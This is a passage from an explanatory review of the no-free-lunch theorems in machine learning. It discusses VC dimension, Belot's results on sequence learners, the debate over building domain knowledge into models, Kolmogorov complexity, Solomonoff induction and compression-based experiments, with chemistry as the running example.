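Igel and Toussaint's other argument is better because it uses a property of the problems themselves. Suppose that chemists grade solubility as 0, 1 or 2, and that molecules differing by one atom never differ by two grades, although some less similar molecules do. Some shuffle of the grades among the molecules will then give a 0 and a 2 to a pair that differs by one atom, which breaks the rule. The set of functions that obey the rule is therefore not closed under permutation. Limiting how many local minima a function can have has a similar effect. Other researchers have shown that common problem types, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are not closed under permutation either.

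Even this shows very little about any particular algorithm. Igel and Toussaint call the result a "free appetizer" because it guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance. The difference can be tiny. Suppose one of a million molecules is a binder and chemists can rule out exactly one candidate. The set of problems is no longer closed, but the best search needs 500,000 tries on average and the worst 500,001.

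Two particular algorithms can also tie on a set that is not closed. In the four-molecule example, a search that tries molecule 1 first and molecule 2 second ties with one that tries them in the opposite order if the binder is equally likely to be either molecule. Both beat a search that starts with molecule 3. Whitley and Rowe's "focused" theorem generalises this to any chosen group of algorithms. McDermott argues that the theorem adds nothing in practice, since nobody has shown that anyone wants to solve the problems needed to balance the averages.

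### What a restricted set of rules guarantees

A hard bias gives a learner a guarantee that holds for every problem, without weighting the problems. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the allowed rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

For example, suppose each molecule is a point on a graph of weight against logP, and each allowed rule classifies molecules as soluble if they fall on a given side of a straight line. Three points that are not in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and for each way there is a line that produces it. No set of four points has a line for every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of these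 rules is therefore 3.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that quadratic curves have a higher VC dimension than straight lines, and that the set of all polynomial curves has an infinite VC dimension. Rules based on the sine curve sin(αx) also have an infinite VC dimension, even though they have only one adjustable parameter, α, so the number of parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension.

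Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 why this number matters. If the VC dimension d is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every allowed rule's training error differs from its true error by at most

c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors then has a true error within twice this amount of the best allowed rule's. If d is infinite, no such guarantee is possible.

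For d = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.24 with 100 examples and 0.024 with 10,000. Rules with a VC dimension of 300 need about 50 times as many examples for the same guarantee. The result also assumes that the training examples and all future cases come independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg warns that a learned rule may become unreliable if the distribution shifts when people start using the rule.

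The guarantee compares the learner only with the best allowed rule, which may be bad. Sterkenburg divides a learned rule's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best allowed rule, and the *estimation error* is how much worse the learned rule is. The theorem limits only the estimation error. If solubility depends on logP and a chemist allows only rules based on weight, more data will lead only to the best rule based on weight.

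Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with their number example, where the straight lines and the cubics beginning x³ − 4x² are equally small families, so learning theory's recommendation to use a small family doesn't settle which one to use. If the true function is f₁(x) = x, the straight lines include it. Each of the cubics agrees with f₁ on at most 3 of the 19 inputs, so even the best has an error of at least 84% when all inputs are equally likely. If the true function is the cubic f₂, the straight lines do equally badly.

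Under uniform weighting, the guarantee is of little use, for the same reason that the cross-validation guarantee is. If a chemist chooses among 10,000 rules for classifying 1,000 compounds whose labels are random, the probability that at least one rule has an error rate of 40% or less is below 3 in 100,000.

With enough data, the chemist can at least discover that the rules are bad. Training error is then close to true error for every allowed rule, so if none of the rules is good, they will all have high training error. The chemist can then try another set, although the theorem doesn't help choose it.

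### Better learners but no best one

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) avoids the dispute about weightings. Here a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is correct.

Every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. After any finite beginning, only one continuation makes all of the learner's later predictions right, so each beginning adds at most one sequence to those it succeeds on. Finite beginnings can be put in a numbered list, so the sequences it succeeds on are *countable*. The set of all infinite sequences is *uncountable*, meaning that no numbered list can include them all.

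Some learners are nevertheless strictly better than others. A learner that always predicts 1 succeeds only on sequences that eventually consist entirely of 1s. An improved version also starts by predicting 1s, but after its first mistake it predicts the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and it switches between the two methods after each further mistake. It still succeeds wherever the original did, because once the remaining terms are all 1s it makes at most one more mistake. It also succeeds on the alternating sequence, where the original fails. Belot proves that any learner can be improved in this way, so there is no best one. Every learner also has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds on none of the same sequences.

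A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their proportion shrinks to zero. The learner that always predicts 1 then succeeds on any pattern of 0s and 1s at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, provided that all other terms are 1s. It therefore succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in a sense that Belot explains with a game. Two players take turns adding terms to a sequence, and one of them wants the learner to fail. On each turn, that player adds terms that contradict the learner's predictions until its error rate so far is at least one half. The error rate therefore reaches at least one half infinitely often, so the learner fails whatever the other player does.

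Belot also considers learners that a computer can run, facing only sequences that a computer can generate. In this case, a learner's successes and failures are both countable. There is still no best learner, and successes are still rare in a more technical version of the game.

Because these results assume nothing about how often each sequence occurs, they do not show that failure is common in practice. The few sequences on which a learner succeeds might include all the ones it encounters. The results also concern only long-run performance. A learner could make a billion mistakes before converging and still count as a success, but it would be of little use to a chemist with 10,000 measurements.

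## What follows from the theorems about domain knowledge

A learner does better than random guessing only on problems that suit its inductive bias. Many researchers conclude directly from this result that designers should build domain knowledge into their models. Others draw a weaker conclusion from the same theorems.

### How researchers use the theorems

In some neural networks for medical imaging, the designer works out some steps in advance from physics or geometry, such as how X-rays passing through a body form an image, and the network learns only the rest. *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (Maier, Köstler and colleagues, 2021) reviews these networks. Maier and colleagues infer from the theorem that nobody can call one learner better than another without knowing something about the application. "As a result," they write, "particularly successful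 machine learning models encode knowledge about their application".

The theorem does not support the phrase "as a result", because whether successful models encode such knowledge depends on the models people have built. Answering that question would require a comparison with successful models that encode very little of it. The theorem is about off-training-set error, which includes error on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Maier and colleagues incorrectly describe this as "out-of-distribution" error.

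Maier and colleagues have a better argument, based on how squared error breaks down. One part, statistical bias, is how far a learner's predictions, averaged over many possible training sets, are from the truth. Another part, variance, is how much the predictions change from one training set to the next. They say knowledge of the true function is the only known way to reduce both. This is a good reason to use domain knowledge when the amount of data is fixed. With more data, however, the variance falls anyway, and a designer can then use a more flexible model with less statistical bias.

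Sutton argues that general methods do best once computing power is plentiful. Maier and colleagues reply that researchers in medical imaging want insight as well as accuracy. That would be a reason to build in domain knowledge even if it didn't improve predictions, and it is unrelated to the theorems.

*Why is QSAR so far behind other forms of machine learning*, a blog post from the company Variational AI, makes a similar argument about drug discovery. QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models predict a compound's biological activity from its structure, and their errors grow the more a compound differs from the training examples. The post argues that a learner can extrapolate some functions correctly only because it cannot extrapolate others, and concludes that learners generalise best when their architecture enforces the regularities of the field. It cites the 1997 theorem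 on optimisation to support this argument, but the relevant theorem is the 1996 one on learning.

Yet the same post reports that almost none of the architectures designed to capture a field's structure have succeeded. Computer vision researchers built in invariance to rotation, scale and viewpoint without improving performance, and natural language researchers gave up parse trees. Variational AI recommends a more modest approach of applying the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the input. This is hard for molecules because, unlike photographs, they have no fixed "up". The post is a company's opinion, and its figures for the value of such detectors come from image classification.

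Other authors draw a weaker conclusion. In physics, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* uses the theorems to argue that some bias is unavoidable, which leaves open "which bias to choose and how explicitly to encode it". *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) uses them to ask what could make any choice of bias legitimate. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) observe that people often cite the theorems to show that each problem needs its own tailored bias, but they disagree.

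### What the theorems leave open

The bias need not be specific to a field. In the oatmeal example, suppose each possible total of tasty bowls is equally likely. A learner sees six of the eight bowls and guesses the more common label for the other two. Its expected error is 2/7, or about 29%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The learner uses no facts about oatmeal, and it would do just as well on eight molecules if every possible number of soluble ones were equally likely.

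Large neural networks may be a practical example. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have succeeded with text, images, audio and physical data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* attributes this success to a soft bias toward simple solutions, which happens to suit data from many fields. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar case and add that a single learner can incorporate even some choices people usually make by hand, such as using a smaller model when data are scarce.

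In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about how general a learner can be. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning, but maintained that the architecture of a general system could still learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

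The theorems don't settle this argument. A system can be specialised compared with the set of all possible functions and still be general compared with the problems people actually have. But "enough data" can mean nearly every possible example. A lookup table can learn any function on the numbers 0 to 18, but only by seeing all 19 labels, which leaves nothing to predict.

In *meta-learning*, a learner acquires its bias from earlier tasks, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this idea to the loss function. Maier and colleagues describe a method that keeps one set of parameters for what the tasks share and another for the current task, so the model can adapt from a few examples. A chemist could train such a model on fifty measured properties and adapt it to a new property with a few dozen compounds. In 2021, however, Maier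 and colleagues knew of no meta-learning method that had beaten ordinary deep learning in practical applications. More recently, general-purpose language models have predicted chemical properties from a few examples, apparently using chemistry they learned from text.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) sums up the theorem as showing that small generalisation error requires knowledge. Strictly speaking, it requires only a bias that matches the problem. Knowledge is a good way to find such a bias, but luck or trial and error can also lead to one.

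A soft bias is enough to beat random guessing. Suppose that after six bowls labelled N, the labelling N, N has a probability of 40% for the two unseen bowls and each of the other three labellings has a probability of 20%. A learner that uses these probabilities rules out no labelling, but it guesses N for both bowls, so its expected error is 40% instead of 50%.

A hard bias can also cause errors that no amount of data will correct. Many graph networks for molecules update their description of each atom using only the atoms bonded to it. Variational AI points out that such networks cannot distinguish some pairs of molecules, however long they train. A standard example is decalin, which has two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl, which has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Every carbon atom in one has a counterpart in the other with the same kinds of neighbours,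 neighbours' neighbours and so on, so the network makes the same prediction for both unless a chemist adds something like ring size to the input. Bonds do matter in chemistry, but a network that uses them this way cannot be right about both molecules for any property on which they differ.

The theorems also give no reason to put the bias in the architecture. They apply to the whole procedure that turns training data into predictions, and two programs that always make the same predictions have the same error, however they work inside. For example, a chemist who wants predicted energies to be invariant under rotation could build that invariance into the architecture or rotate every molecule to a standard orientation before the model receives it.

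Even an approximate method can help a great deal. Variational AI quotes results on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A plain network with no built-in knowledge of images classified 31.7% correctly when its training images included randomly shifted and flipped copies, but only 8.7% without them. A network with small pattern detectors reached 56.5%, even though it could not pass information between parts of the image until the final step. The last figure comes from a different study, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the architecture helped more than the extra copies did, which could only be learned by experiment.

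Where a designer puts domain knowledge matters in practice. Maier and colleagues note that adding a physical law to the loss penalizes violations during training but does not guarantee that the model's outputs will satisfy the law on new cases. An architecture that can only produce outputs consistent with the law does guarantee this.

Most importantly, the theorems don't identify the right bias, and *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* calls identifying it an open problem. Even within chemistry, the right choice depends on the task. An isolated molecule has the same energy as its mirror image, so a model of energies can safely treat the two as identical. But one form of carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are not mirror-symmetric, so a model that predicts smell should not have this symmetry built in. A chemist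 can work this out from what is known about receptors, without the theorems.

Often nobody knows enough to choose the right inductive bias. Maier and colleagues write that the literature has no satisfactory answer to which invariances to build into a network, or in what order. Researchers mostly find out by trial and error, which they jokingly call "graduate student descent". The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (2024), on AI research in chemistry, says that chemists enjoy adding quantum-chemical descriptors and physical constraints to their models, but warns that understanding a problem is different from being able to design an algorithm that solves it. Its example is language. Researchers knew a lot about linguistics but did not get models like ChatGPT until they trained on massive datasets. The lecture gives domain experts the different job of deciding what the problem is and how it fits into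 a wider picture.

### Data-only and model-dependent learners

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two kinds of learner to explain how a chemist's choice of bias can still be justified. A *data-only learner* takes a training set S and returns a rule A(S) that depends only on S. A *model-dependent learner* also takes a set F of candidate rules, chosen by its user, and returns A(S, F).

The no-free-lunch theorems are about data-only learners, but many standard methods are model-dependent. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, needs a set of rules F to choose from, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. A Bayesian learner likewise needs a prior probability for each candidate, and cross-validation needs a list of learners to compare.

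A model-dependent learner can be judged by how well it does with the class of rules F it receives. If F has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples empirical risk minimisation comes close to the best rule in F, whereas a learner that picks the rule with the most training errors comes close to the worst.

Mathematics therefore justifies the method, but the user has to justify the choice of F. Suppose a chemist wants to predict solubility and allows only rules based on melting point and logP. To dissolve, molecules have to leave their crystal and mix with water. A high melting point usually means that the crystal holds them tightly, and a high logP means that they mix more readily with oil than with water. This claim about crystals and water is a reason to expect a good rule in F, and the chemist doesn't have to show that the universe as a whole is favorable to learning.

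Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this with a view some philosophers hold about induction. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused two claims. Every inductive inference relies on some assumption, but it does not follow that they all rely on the same one. On this *local* view, a chemist predicting solubility and a doctor reading an X-ray rely on different assumptions, and neither needs a general principle that nature is uniform. Marc Lange disagreed, citing cases from the history of science in which people drew inductive conclusions with very little theory to rely on. Someone starting work on an unfamiliar class of materials may be in that position.

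This is consistent with the theorems. Once the chemist has chosen F, the method and F together form a data-only learner, which will fail on problems where F contains no good rule. But the chemist chose F for this problem and can choose a different F for the next.

The distinction explains how domain knowledge can justify a choice of model, but it doesn't show that F has to come from chemistry. F could be every rule that a large general-purpose network can express, and the justification could be that such networks have worked well in other fields.

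Another difficulty with neural networks is that a large network can express so many rules that knowing F helps little in predicting which one it will return. That depends heavily on the starting parameters and on how the training procedure adjusts them, so a chemist cannot simply inspect F and defend it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the separation between method and model is much more contentious for deep learning.

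Boge and Mosig object that learning-theoretic guarantees only move the problem of justification back a step, because they rely on assumptions that are often unrealistic. The main one is that all cases come independently from the same distribution. They mention a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise images from a device in an emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. This improved its predictions on the data at hand but would not help in other clinics. Drug discovery has a similar difficulty, because chemists deliberately design compounds that differ from those they have tested. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their justification depends on how the user has set up the learning problem, including this assumption.

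### Chemical knowledge also comes from experience

A chemist who defends F with chemistry relies on what earlier chemists learned from experiments. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to this kind of learning, and cite a 2023 paper by Wolpert for the same point.

Suppose a field contains only eight molecules, and a property is a yes-or-no label for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. Chemists have measured 20 of these properties, and two very similar molecules had the same label every time. The next property could still be any of the 256, including the 128 in which the two molecules have different labels, although most people would expect them to agree again.

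In general, suppose there are N properties, each of which gives one of k labels to each of n molecules, and chemists know m of the properties in full. Then there are k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ ways to fill in the rest. Each of the kⁿ possible labelings of the molecules is the next property in exactly k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of these.

Evolution faces the same problem, because selection can only strengthen a bias that a population already has. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real populations started with one, since simple molecular machinery can compute some functions more easily than others. This may explain how living things came to have a useful bias, but it doesn't justify the bias from scratch, because everything we know about early molecules comes from experience.

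Wolpert rejected appeals to prior knowledge in the 1990s. Thornton (1999), in *There is No Free Lunch but the Starter is Cheap*, reports that Wolpert demanded "a proof based completely on first principles" that problems are non-uniform, and tries to provide one. Thornton first distinguishes tasks where the label depends on particular input values from tasks where it depends on a relation between them. In the first kind, cases with the same label tend to cluster, which helps a learner that compares new cases with similar old ones. Parity, where the label records whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is an extreme example of the second kind. Changing any one digit changes the label, so the most similar cases always have the opposite label.

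Thornton argues that in some situations a learner's assumptions are effectively guaranteed to be correct, and that these situations may be common enough to explain why standard methods generalise well. People can use logic alone to distinguish these situations from others, but not to determine which kind the next problem will be. They can learn how often each kind occurs only from experience, so the regress remains.

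Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that tracing a chemist's assumptions back soon leads to beliefs that nobody reached by machine learning, and justifying those beliefs is the ordinary problem of induction. They do not claim to end this regress. The measurements in the training set also rely on assumptions about instruments and samples that chemists learned from experience, so someone who rejects chemical knowledge on these grounds has no reason to trust the data either.

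The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than Hume's original problem, because justifying a series of specific assumptions seems better to him than relying on one enormous, untestable assumption about the world. A chemist can check whether melting point really affects solubility, even though the check will rely on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the advantage but do not think it settles the matter.

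The local reply also doesn't explain why learning works as well as it does. Wolpert asked how people draw such good inferences with such limited prior knowledge, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the question is still open. It is especially pressing for deep networks, which succeed in many fields even though nobody has clearly described the assumptions built into them.

Boge and Mosig propose testing a learner's bias by experiment. Their example is a network that classifies tissue samples as cancerous or not and marks the regions that led to its decision. If the explanation is that the marked regions contain tumour, a laboratory can check by staining the same sample for known cancer genes. Similarly, if a model attributes a compound's toxicity to one of its substructures, a chemist could make the compound without that substructure and test it. Boge and Mosig concede that this shifts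 the problem again, since someone has to find an explanation that can be tested. But such tests can expose a bad bias that cross-validation would miss, such as the one in the pneumonia system.

The regress gives no reason to prefer a general bias to a chemical one. Ebtekar and colleagues respond to it with a preference for short programs, but that preference also has to come from outside the data.

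## Whether a general preference for simplicity is enough

The main alternative to building in domain knowledge is one broad bias that suits most real fields. On this view, a learner should be able to express almost any rule and should prefer the simplest one that fits, whether the data are about molecules, airline delays or text. Most people show this preference when they pick f₁(x) = x over the cubic f₂. Stating it precisely requires a measure of simplicity that is not tied to polynomials or any other family of rules.

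### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A very short program can output a string of a million 1s. A record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about a million bits long, because the record has no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain all of it.

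Almost all strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, but only 2⁹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 90 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings can therefore have a program that short. In general, fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits have a complexity below n − k.

The labels in a learning problem also form a string when listed in a fixed order. Learning depends on how complex that string is for a program that can read the inputs. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, each label copies the last bit of its input. If the inputs look random, so do the labels, but a very short program can produce the labels from the inputs. Under uniform weighting, the labels are like independent coin tosses, so nearly all the weight falls on problems with no pattern for a learner to find.

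### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a weighting that favours short programs. The *universal prior* of a string is the probability that a computer's output begins with that string when its program is written by coin tosses. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next digit of a sequence by applying Bayes' rule to this prior. In effect, it combines the predictions of all programs, giving more weight to those that are short and have predicted well so far.

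The method comes with a guarantee about its *log loss*. A prediction that gave probability p to what actually happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. Let M(x) be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the whole sequence x, and ν(x) the probability that one particular program gives to it. If that program has weight w in the mixture, then M(x) is at least w ν(x), because w ν(x) is one of the terms that add up to M(x). Taking logarithms gives

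log₂(1/M(x)) − log₂(1/ν(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

The left side is the *regret*, the amount by which the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds the program's. For a 100-bit program, which has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the regret is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. If the program predicts the sequence perfectly, its loss is zero, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits in total. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the wrong digit a higher probability than the right one, so it can make at most 100 such mistakes.

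### Lattimore and Hutter's argument

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) dispute the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems make domain knowledge necessary. They accept the theorems but reject the uniform weighting of problems, and propose the universal prior instead. They argue that this prior favours structured problems over random ones without favouring one kind of structure over another.

Lattimore and Hutter first show that some learner beats chance under a prior that favours rules with short programs. The learner sees the labels of all but a few cases. If all those labels are 1, it guesses 1 for the rest, and otherwise it uses a guess that does no worse than chance. The rule "always 1" has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many cases there are. A rule that gives 1 everywhere except on some of the last few cases needs a program that specifies the exceptions, so its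 share shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be tiny.

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with the training examples. When the examples are a small random sample and the inputs are simple to list, its error rate on the other cases is at most about

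2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of training examples).

If the labelling has a complexity of 500 bits and 100,000 of the 10 million cases are used for training, this bound is 1%. The exact bound also includes constants of roughly 100 to 500 bits each, which could add another percentage point.

A preference for simplicity can fail when the training sample is not random. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first bit. A learner that prefers simple rules and is trained only on the first eight inputs, which are all labelled 0, will predict 0 for every input and get the other eight wrong. A chemist who has measured only one family of compounds may be in the same position.

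### How far real data compress

Goldblum and colleagues tested in several ways whether this bias suits real problems. They first compressed two standard datasets with an ordinary compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 MB, and a collection of recorded speech to 8.4 GB. After they shuffled the contents, the same program compressed them only to 837 MB and 9.7 GB, so much of the compression came from order in the data. If the reviews had been random, the probability of compressing them this far would have been less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

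In supervised learning, the relevant data are the labels. A trained model can compress them because labels to which it assigns high probability need only short codes. If the model assigns the correct label probability p, that label takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The full description must also include the model and the code that runs it.

For example, writing out the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes takes about 20.8 kilobytes. A model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 1 kilobyte. Goldblum and colleagues needed about 2.5 kilobytes of code, so the model in this example saves space if its parameters fit into about 17 kilobytes. To keep their networks that small, they trained each one by adjusting only 250 to 5,000 numbers, which they stored at low precision. They compressed the labels of two image datasets and most of the tabular datasets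 they tried, after balancing the classes so that guessing the most common label would not help.

The same reasoning gives them a new no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose n cases have random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss on these cases of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where c is a small constant, K(p) is the classifier's complexity, and the loss uses natural logarithms. Guessing at random has a loss of ln C. To do much better, a classifier would have to compress the labels, and random labels almost never compress. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier of 10,000 bits can reduce the loss by only about 1%. A lookup table can reduce it to zero, but the table is as long as the labels.

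This theorem applies to almost every individual set of random labels, whereas the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem is about an average over problems. It also shows that learning is impossible because the labels are incompressible. Real labels that can be compressed don't have this property, although a particular learner may still fail to find the pattern in them.

### Image networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues then applied convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each column into a pixel and trained a small network to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were wrong for this data.

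The networks still generalised well. To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues used a bound on the error of a model that compresses to K bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and a million examples, the square root is about 0.06 at 99% confidence. In the experiments, the bound was close to the measured test error, so the networks' small compressed size was enough to account for most of their performance.

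This is good evidence that a learner can succeed with the wrong domain assumptions. It does not show that the right ones would have been useless, because the network was compared with its theoretical bound, not with a method designed for tables.

### Sequences from language models

In another set of experiments, Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave to different number sequences. They generated the sequences from short formulas made of addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probability than much smaller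 versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they repeated the test with randomly initialized, untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model. The sequences consisted of two symbols, and a sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Among sequences of length 10, the models produced simple ones far more often than complex ones.

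The results for longer sequences show how small this initial preference is. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of length 100, with these average complexities:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is too consistent to be chance, but it is less than 1% of the drop that training produced in the larger model. By this measure, which detects only repetition, most of the preference for simplicity in a working language model came from its data.

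### Choosing a model automatically

Goldblum and colleagues argue that cross-validation can replace an expert's choice of learner and needs little data. Suppose someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back cases. They calculate that, with probability above 99%, the chosen model's true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those cases. Their own formula gives a tighter bound of 2.4 points.

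The required number of cases is small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of models, but 20,000 held-back cases is a lot in chemistry. With 200 held-back compounds, the same formula allows a gap of 24 points for 100 million models and 15 points for only 100. Training 100 million models is also infeasible, and Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical.

The list of candidate models also has to contain a good one. Goldblum and colleagues point out that good models have short descriptions. One strong image classifier fits into 280 characters of code, and a few lines are enough to specify rotation symmetry. A search through all short programs would therefore include models with the right symmetries, even if no physicist had suggested them. In practice, people search much shorter lists and rely partly on expert knowledge to choose what goes on them.

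Goldblum and colleagues also built a single learner for small and large datasets. They combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a large transformer, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
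| Combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but was three points worse on CIFAR-100. A soft preference for the smaller model therefore mostly replaced the expert's choice between the two models.

### Varying the preference for simplicity

These experiments show that networks prefer simple rules, but not that this preference makes them generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the preference while keeping the architecture the same (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025).

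Mingard and colleagues trained a network to learn functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers estimated a function's complexity with a standard compression method. Their network had ten layers of 40 units each, and they weakened its preference for simple functions by increasing the spread of its random starting parameters. They trained each version on 64 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64.

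On simple target functions, the version of the network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors than the other version. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. On very complex targets, both versions did badly.

Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so complex functions were still more likely in total. With the stronger preference, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity.

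Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse: why large networks generalise at all, and how to make a network that already generalises do better. Their experiment addresses the first. On the second, they say that changes of architecture and data augmentation can bring important improvements. Someone can therefore accept their explanation of why networks generalise and still build knowledge of chemistry into a model.

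### Soft preferences and symmetry

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends that designers combine a model that can represent almost anything with a soft bias towards simple solutions. Wilson, who also worked on the experiments with tables and language models, considers hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

Wilson tested this with a polynomial that could use powers up to x¹⁵, with a penalty that grew with the power, and compared it with a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. The test used three functions and several training set sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial matched or beat both in every case.

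Wilson also cites a 2021 study of soft symmetry by Marc Finzi and colleagues. For molecules, a model with a soft preference for rotation symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and it needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. The soft version did much better where a symmetry was only approximate or absent.

This is a good argument for soft biases over hard ones, but not for general biases over specific ones. The soft model's designers still had to know that rotation was the relevant symmetry and build in a preference for it. Their method is another way to use domain knowledge, with the advantage that data can correct it.

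### Where background knowledge enters

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of short programs, is the right tool, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Pointing to past successes does not answer the question, because doing so relies on experience and so leads back to the regress.

Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with *accessibility*. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it from what one already has. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, someone without the play needs the full text or a compressed copy, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. They call everything a learner can consult the learner's *information vantage point*. Formally, this is a string q that every program can read without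 adding to the program's length.

Their learner is Solomonoff induction with access to q. They compare it with any rival predictor, whose code is p, on any data x. Write D(x | q) for the complexity of the data to someone who has q, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces x with the help of q. They prove that

regret ≤ D(x | q) − D(x | q, p) + a constant.

The right side measures how much the rival's code helps to describe the data, beyond what q already provides. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. The paper also proves that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers.

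Chemistry can enter this bound through p or through q. Suppose a chemist's model predicts whether each of 10,000 compounds is soluble, and its code is 5,000 bits of chemical rules. A learner with no access to chemistry may have a regret of about 5,000 bits, or half a bit per compound, which is large given that a coin toss loses only one bit per compound. With 10 million compounds, the same 5,000 bits come to 0.0005 bits per compound. If the rules are already in q, the chemist's code adds nothing and the regret is at most a constant, whatever the size of the dataset.

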